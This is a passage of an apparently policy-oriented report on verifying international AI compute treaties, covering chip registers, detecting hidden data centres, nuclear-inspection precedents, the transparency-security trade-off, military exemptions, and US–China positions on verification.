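| Whistleblowers | A small, loyal team | Established in other fields | Little preparation |
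| Interviews | Well-rehearsed lies | Established in arms control | Little preparation |
| National intelligence | Good counterintelligence | In use | None for states with strong agencies |

Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Their plan needs purpose-built devices in data centres and at least one data centre that both sides have checked.

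The chance of catching a violation depends heavily on how independent the layers are. If a violation had a 50% chance of escaping each of six independent layers, it would escape all six about 1.6% of the time. But a hidden building could defeat the chip logs, taps and sensors together, and a small loyal team could defeat all three layers that rely on people. If the three layers in each group always succeeded or failed together, the violation would escape 25% of the time. The two groups also support each other. A state that wanted to sabotage its own chips would need engineers, and someone with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design.

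### A register of chips

The first premise depends on a list of who owns which chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend building it by following chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only three firms make the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, follow them to a declared data centre, and revisit a random sample until the owner destroys the chips.

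Chips that already exist are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China without naming owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the remainder but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. If these were as fast as H100s and one state had them all, they could do about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 90 days, above every limit in the table. The chips are probably scattered among many owners, but public records are still far from supporting the first premise.

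Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located the data centres that held about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large data centres. Under a treaty, states would have to declare the locations, and inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. For later chips, timing their replies to servers around the world might verify their location, since a signal takes longer to travel further. But a thief who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

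If the parties could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the treaty took effect. They could also make the accounting easier by switching some chips off, because checking that a chip has no power is much simpler than working out what it is computing.

### Looking for hidden data centres

An AI data centre can usually be detected by how it gets rid of heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the building could cover only 2,000 square metres but would need large cooling equipment, which is rare on buildings of that size. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

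A satellite-image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to check individually, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as a site with 100 chips.

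The 10,000-chip figure comes from one analysis of public data and holds only if nobody is hiding the site. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state that tried hard might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. The missing 10,000 chips in the worked example could therefore be in a secret building that satellites would probably not detect.

Satellites are still useful for checking what companies and governments announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with public statements about a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and finds inconsistencies at both.

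A state might also put its chips under the sea, where the water would cool them. Teague and colleagues studied whether a training run on 100,000 H100s could work there. It would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which existing undersea cables can deliver. Repairs would be the main difficulty. Llama 3's training had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and fixing many faults in such clusters requires someone to unplug or clean a part by hand. The state would therefore have to install a great many spares.

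Satellites would be unlikely to detect the warm water except in shallow, calm seas, but construction would be hard to hide. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills to building the pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues think a state would find it easier to build underground or disguise the site as another kind of factory. (Their main objection is weaker for running finished models, since small groups of chips can work separately and one fault doesn't stop the rest.)

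### Models that need no new training

Suppose a state trained a powerful model in 2025 and joins a treaty in 2027. No treaty logs exist for its chips' work in 2025, so the Verifier can't match that work to declared models. The state can leave the model off its list and keep its weights on a drive in a safe. Chip accounting might expose the model when someone runs it, but not before. Inspectors could compare old purchase records and electricity bills with the models the state says it trained. The people who trained the model may provide better evidence, since they could notice that it was missing from the declaration.

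Stolen weights raise the same problem, because the thief skips the training that chip accounting is best at detecting. Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing theft by keeping a model's weights inside a heavily secured data centre and monitoring everything that runs there. Baker and colleagues think chip features or network taps might be able to show that the weights never leave the monitored chips in readable form, which would let a Verifier control even small-scale use. They consider sensors too imprecise for this, and the personnel layers unreliable because so few people would need to know.

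Neither approach can recall weights that a developer has already published. Anyone could have a copy, and a state could run one on a few unregistered chips. A treaty could list the published models and limit their use in large data centres, but it couldn't credibly guarantee that nobody was running them elsewhere.

### Many small sites and falling costs

A state could split 10,000 chips among 100 containers, each too small to stand out, but training one model across all of them is difficult. In the simplest method, after each training step, every site sends the others an update as large as the model. For the 500-billion-weight model, each update is a terabyte and takes more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line. Newer methods exchange updates less often. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training across many sites will lose almost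 no efficiency, in which case rules would have to cover small data centres too.

For declared sites, Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside and a very slow one to the outside. Text can pass through the slow link because a token takes up only a few bytes, but training updates are too large. This would keep declared sites from secretly combining their chips to train a model, though it would do nothing about undeclared sites.

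A company might also divide a job among cloud providers so that each part looks too small to report. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring and propose a way for providers to detect it. Their method assumes that the providers want to catch the customer, which wouldn't hold if a government had ordered the split.

Consumer graphics cards are even harder to track, since no proposed register covers the cards in people's homes. Holding the 500-billion-weight model would take 42 cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and they would run it slowly. Training a frontier model would take many thousands of cards. Baker and colleagues concede that training this way would defeat their technical layers, which focus on AI chips, but they think such a large network would involve many accomplices, one of whom might reveal it.

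All these gaps grow as AI gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that fall came entirely from better models and software, 10,000 hidden chips could do next year what takes 130,000 today. Some of it probably comes from cheaper chips, which wouldn't help a state whose hidden chips are old, and the estimate covers running models, not training them. But even with much slower improvement, a gap that is tolerable now would soon become dangerous.

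Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the amount of computation needed for a violation falls. They expect tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones to work for longer, because inspectors deal with those chips one at a time. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defences before others can build equally capable ones.

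### What nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting. The declaration had been correct about the material it listed, and checking it more carefully would not have exposed the programme.

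The agency then began to look for undeclared activity as well. Under the Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997, participating states must also declare sites such as uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs, which may pick up traces of enriched uranium long after the work has stopped.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the older system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, in Iraq and elsewhere. In every case, though, the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before the state had a bomb. The review finds no known major failures in the verification of START, New START or the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, although few states are known to have attempted serious violations.

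An AI inspectorate could copy some of these methods, monitoring the chip supply chain as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium mines and centrifuge factories. Baker and colleagues also point to the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design during construction, which could reveal a secret room of chips inside a declared data centre. Swabs have no good equivalent, because a chip that has lost power keeps no trace of a forbidden model it ran earlier unless the run was logged.

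Inspectors also had more time in the nuclear cases, because a secret programme usually needs years to produce enough material for a bomb. The IAEA has an agreed measure of how much material matters (8 kilograms of plutonium, for example), and the parties to an AI treaty would need a similar figure for computation.

### How much certainty is enough

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The two sides never settled the difference, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

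Opponents of the nuclear test ban stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on assumptions about geology, construction and the other evidence a cheat would leave. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, where opponents of a treaty could cite underwater data centres or networks of gaming cards as proof that verification is hopeless. Daley proposes that the parties test such scenarios together and publish how uncertain the results are, so that anyone who demands more access has to show a real weakness.

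In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. Governments find this difficult when the stakes are high. American planners, for example, never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. Panda also thinks that politics has held back nuclear verification more than technology has. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues similarly, from an engineering perspective, that a system doesn't have to make every secret AI job physically impossible, because a high enough chance of exposure deters a covert adversary.

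The opposing case is that one hidden model could be decisive, whereas a few hidden warheads would hardly matter. The drafters of the proposed treaty banning superintelligence fear that a single superintelligent AI could kill everyone, which no later penalty could remedy. Penalties also fail to deter a state that expects to gain enough from cheating. Daley warns that if the Verifier discovers a training run only after the state has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

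If a small lead could become permanent, the leading state would also have less reason to join. Daley therefore considers a more modest agreement, in which both sides may continue developing AI but must declare large training runs in advance. Missing one small run would do less harm under this agreement, because it is meant to prevent major surprises rather than stop every dangerous model. A register of chips, monitoring of large data centres and ordinary intelligence work could plausibly give enough assurance for that purpose within a few years.

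They would give much less assurance under the draft treaty, whose threshold is 16 H100s. Satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 of them, some 600 times as many. Below that size, the Verifier would depend mostly on the chip register and on people willing to talk.

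## What states would have to reveal and what they may refuse

To look for models that a state hasn't declared, inspectors need to know where its chips are, visit its data centres and question its engineers. A rival could use the same knowledge to plan a missile strike, break into the computers or copy the weights. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They argue that it is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

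### Too little access or too much

Coe and Vaynman model two states that would both save money by agreeing on limits. One could arm in secret, and the other could respond by attacking or by arming too. If we ignore the discount on future gains, the first state will comply as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the value the agreement saves, which the other side can offer as a reward for complying. *G* is what the new weapons would gain, and *k* is what they cost. A state that cheats loses the reward whether monitors find the programme or the finished weapons reveal it. The condition therefore sets a minimum for τ.

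With more monitoring, the inspecting state also learns more about its rival's weaknesses. Above some level of τ, that state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement, so τ has a maximum too. The maximum also depends on what the host could gain by expelling the inspectors and then arming. If deterring cheating takes a 60% chance of detection, but the host can safely allow only enough access for a 40% chance, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

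In the model, agreement therefore fails when spying alone can't deter cheating and the inspections that would deter it are too dangerous to allow. The states can agree without inspections if spying is enough. They could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing of military use.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Warships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies could count them. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspections, which Britain opposed partly to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material had run.

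Iraq faced a worse version of the problem after 1991. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes was responsible for protecting him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after suspending its programmes, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. Likewise, a state that kept inspectors out of a military data centre might be hiding a forbidden model or only the building's weak points.

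Coe and Vaynman's cases include arms races that account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off isn't the only thing that matters, though. Vaynman argues in a later book that political uncertainty within a state, such as a change of leader, can also make an agreement possible.

AI looks like a hard case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. They expect the trade-off between transparency and security to be worse when the limited item is small, quick to deploy, usable at many sites and similar to civilian goods, as model weights are. An inspector who copies the weights also obtains the model, whereas inspecting a missile does not give the inspector the missile. But many AI data centres belong to companies and contain no military secrets, and cryptography could raise the chance of detecting violations without exposing much more. Harack and colleagues point out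 that a check that revealed only whether a state complied would involve no trade-off.

### What leaks when the cryptography works

Every check described so far reveals some extra information. Even if nobody can open a commitment without permission, a rival can see when declarations arrive and which chips the logs come from.

Logs of plain hashes would reveal the most. If a state splits a model over 16 H100 chips, the same 16 hashes appear in the logs wherever the model runs. Each H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a rival can infer that the model takes up at most 1.28 terabytes. The rival can also see which sites run the model and the day a new version replaces it.

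| What a rival could learn | What gives it away | Countermeasure | Cost to the Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many models a state has | Number of entries in the inventory, or of different hashes in the logs | Dummy entries that bring the list to a fixed length | Most entries opened at random are empty |
| How often they change | New entries and new hashes | Declarations on fixed dates | A model can run for weeks before it is on the list |
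| How large they are | Number of chips per copy, or length of proofs | Size ranges and padded proofs | Less accurate accounting for chip time |
| Which sites run them | The same hashes at several sites | A fresh random number in every logged hash, and logs pooled across sites | No automatic alarm for an unlisted model, and no hint of which building to visit |
| When a new one appears | The first new entry, or the end of a series of checkpoints | Delayed opening | Violations come to light late |

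Dummy entries weaken random inspections more than they seem to. If a list of 1,000 entries has only 50 real models, inspectors who open 100 at random will find about five. If a state also hid one untested model among the dummies, the inspectors would have only a 10% chance of finding it. It would be better for the state to prove in zero knowledge that every entry is either empty or has a valid test result, much as the Warhead Passport proves that updates follow the rules.

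If declarations were monthly, a state could run a new model for up to a month before declaring it. The treaty could prevent this by banning the use of undeclared models, but a company that updates its model every week would then have to delay some versions by almost a month.

Hiding a model's exact size makes it harder to account for how chips are used. Suppose the inventory gives only ranges, and a model with 260 billion weights is listed as having 256 to 512 billion. A Verifier that allowed for the largest model in that range would accept almost twice as much chip time as the actual model needs, and the state could use the excess for something else. It would be safer to keep exact sizes inside the sealed audit environment and do the accounting there.

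Adding a random number to every logged hash would stop a rival from tracking models across sites. But it would also make every hash look unfamiliar, so an unlisted one could no longer trigger the automatic inspection that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose for anomalies. The Verifier would have to rely on random audits, which are slow to catch a model that runs on only a few chips.

If a state may delay opening a sealed entry for six months, it can run a forbidden model for that long before the Verifier can read the model's entry. The delay therefore has to be shorter than the time a cheating state would need to gain a lasting advantage.

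States could instead give the details to an international body that kept them secret. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes confidential lists of the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states file with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Krawec rates their feasibility as low for now, because no body has the power to demand them. The CIA's use of the Iraq inspections also gives states reason to doubt that such a body could keep their secrets.

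### Military and intelligence models

Armed forces have the strongest reasons to refuse. If AI chips become an important part of military power, Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist telling a rival where all the chips are. Even in peacetime, someone could use the locations to help plan a cyberattack.

A treaty could include military models anyway. The inventory would then prove the most, because the state would be claiming to run no other models in any data centre. To keep locations secret, Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in shipping containers, which would carry monitoring equipment but could move to undisclosed places. The Verifier would know what a container was running but not where it was, so it could not make surprise visits. Models inside weapons would be even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on AI-enabled weapons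 would be verifiable only to a very limited extent today, and to a limited extent after five years of serious effort.

An exemption by site would probably be the easiest to negotiate. Each state would name, say, ten bases that inspectors may not enter. But the inventory would not cover the models at those bases, and a state could copy a forbidden model to one of them over an ordinary cable. It could also keep adding chips there. The Verifier could limit the added chips by counting deliveries at the gate or capping the site's electricity supply, though a military might object to that as well.

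A quota would instead exempt a fixed number of chips, wherever they were. Its advantage is that the Verifier can calculate the worst case. At 40% of top speed, it takes 79 H100s to do 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year, 793 to do 10<sup>25</sup> and about 79,300 to do 10<sup>27</sup>. If the training limit were 10<sup>27</sup>, a state with a million chips could exempt 50,000 for its armed forces, and those chips still could not break the limit within a year. If the limit were 10<sup>24</sup>, the state could exempt only 78, too few to be of much use to a large military.

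Even 78 chips could run four copies of the 500-billion-weight model from earlier examples, so a quota can't prevent a state from secretly using a finished model. The state could also combine its exempt chips with any it had hidden. With 50,000 exempt chips and 40,000 hidden ones, it could exceed 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year.

A state could also commit to its military models now and open the commitments later, perhaps after five years. This would preserve evidence, but until then the Verifier wouldn't know whether the models were permitted or whether the state had left any out. The state could also withdraw from the treaty before opening them.

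A quota combined with delayed commitments seems the best compromise. The quota would limit how much secret work is possible, and the commitments would make it risky to lie about that work. But this compromise depends on a high training limit. Under a treaty like the draft with a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, any exemption large enough to satisfy a major military would also be large enough to break that limit.

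### American and Chinese positions

On 24 November 2026, researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which turns broad goals for AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections and interviews would presumably count as oversight, zero-knowledge proofs as proof, and network taps and chip logs as infrastructure. Shih and colleagues stress that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing, and talks with officials and industry.

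Some authors in both countries hope that cryptography will ease the dispute over access. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that Beijing and Washington can cooperate without first trusting each other. Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University, wants tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and independent checks that don't expose weights or trade secrets. A Lawfare article makes much the same case to American readers, arguing that each country could run agreed code on its private data and show the other only the result.

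Dong doesn't think verification can take the politics out of AI, because the two sides would still argue over where to draw red lines and who supplies the test data. In Dong's account, Beijing sees safety tests built around American companies' closed models as serving those companies, while Washington is little reassured by Chinese safety pledges that no outsider has checked. Yuyuan Tantian's *Picking the “Low-Hanging Fruit” of China–US AI Cooperation* (2026), from a Chinese state-media account, likewise objects to global standards that the United States would write without China. It names the prevention of misuse and a channel for AI incidents as the topics most ready for agreement, neither of which would require a list of models.

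Requests for access to models can easily look hostile. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Chinese researchers consider such access necessary for a meaningful safety assessment, and that Washington can read this view as pressure to hand over technology. The American government's close work with AI companies strengthens Beijing's suspicion that those companies are part of the national-security state.

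It is also unclear who could approve an inventory. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows the most about testing models, but it can't license or block them. The National Security Agency has far more influence and will expect a major role. The Energy Department and its laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. In China, the Foreign Ministry leads international talks on AI but can't direct the military, the internet regulator or the state planning commission. China's AI safety association doesn't test models itself, although some of its member institutions do.

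An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which security agencies test new models for cyberattack skills. The benchmark they use is classified because its thresholds might reveal something about American cyber operations. But a treaty that limited those skills would need a threshold that both countries knew.

The US and Chinese governments are tightening their control of advanced models. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reports that China is considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. According to Asia Society, the US government used export-control law in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Fable 5. Under strict enough rules, a company might need a licence just to load its weights in a room that contains a rival state's computer. A treaty would therefore need to include an exception to each country's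 export laws.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a way to avoid the problem for now, drawing on a proposal for "parallel" action by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. The two countries would share their assessments of particular risks and their methods for reducing them, but neither would make its own measures conditional on the other's. They would not have to reveal their models, but they would have no way to check what the other was doing.

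### Would a security service allow the equipment?

A sceptic would say that states would reject all these designs, because no security service would let a rival install a device in an important data centre. The device might record secrets or shut the data centre down during a crisis. The service would also have little to gain from agreeing, since it would get the blame if anything went wrong.

Cankaya's one-way optical links address much of the first worry, but they don't remove the danger of sabotage. The proposed tap that rewrites network traffic has to sit in the traffic's path, so a hidden instruction could make it disconnect the data centre. The host could build an emergency bypass, but inspectors would want to seal it because traffic could use it to avoid the tap.

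The secret data also doesn't have to leave the host's territory. The sealed audit environment could stand next to the data centre, with the host's guards outside. A service would still have to trust that the rival's computer inside couldn't transmit through the walls and that nobody would carry it out afterwards.

Gradual disclosure would probably help the most. The parties could begin by verifying a single narrow claim at commercial data centres. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of showing that a cluster is running a specific model that has passed certain tests. Sites with more secrets could follow once both sides had experience with the equipment. The early stages would prove little about secret projects, but they would let each security service study the devices where a failure would do the least harm. Harack and colleagues advise states to stop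 putting AI chips next to sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections expose less.

The two countries could also develop the equipment together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) weighs the risk that joint research would leak sensitive knowledge and finds that verification is one of the areas best suited to such research. *Local detours on a narrow path* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already works with Chinese regulators to inspect civil nuclear sites in China. This is some precedent for admitting foreign inspectors, though it applies better to commercial data centres than to military ones.

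The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles suggests that a security service's first answer need not be final. Early in the talks, the United States demanded inspections of missile sites anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed stealth and radar technology to Soviet inspectors. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

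In the second round of talks, American negotiators proposed access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. By then, Soviet political leaders had decided that their military's objections were meant more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. The United States accepted the arrangement knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.
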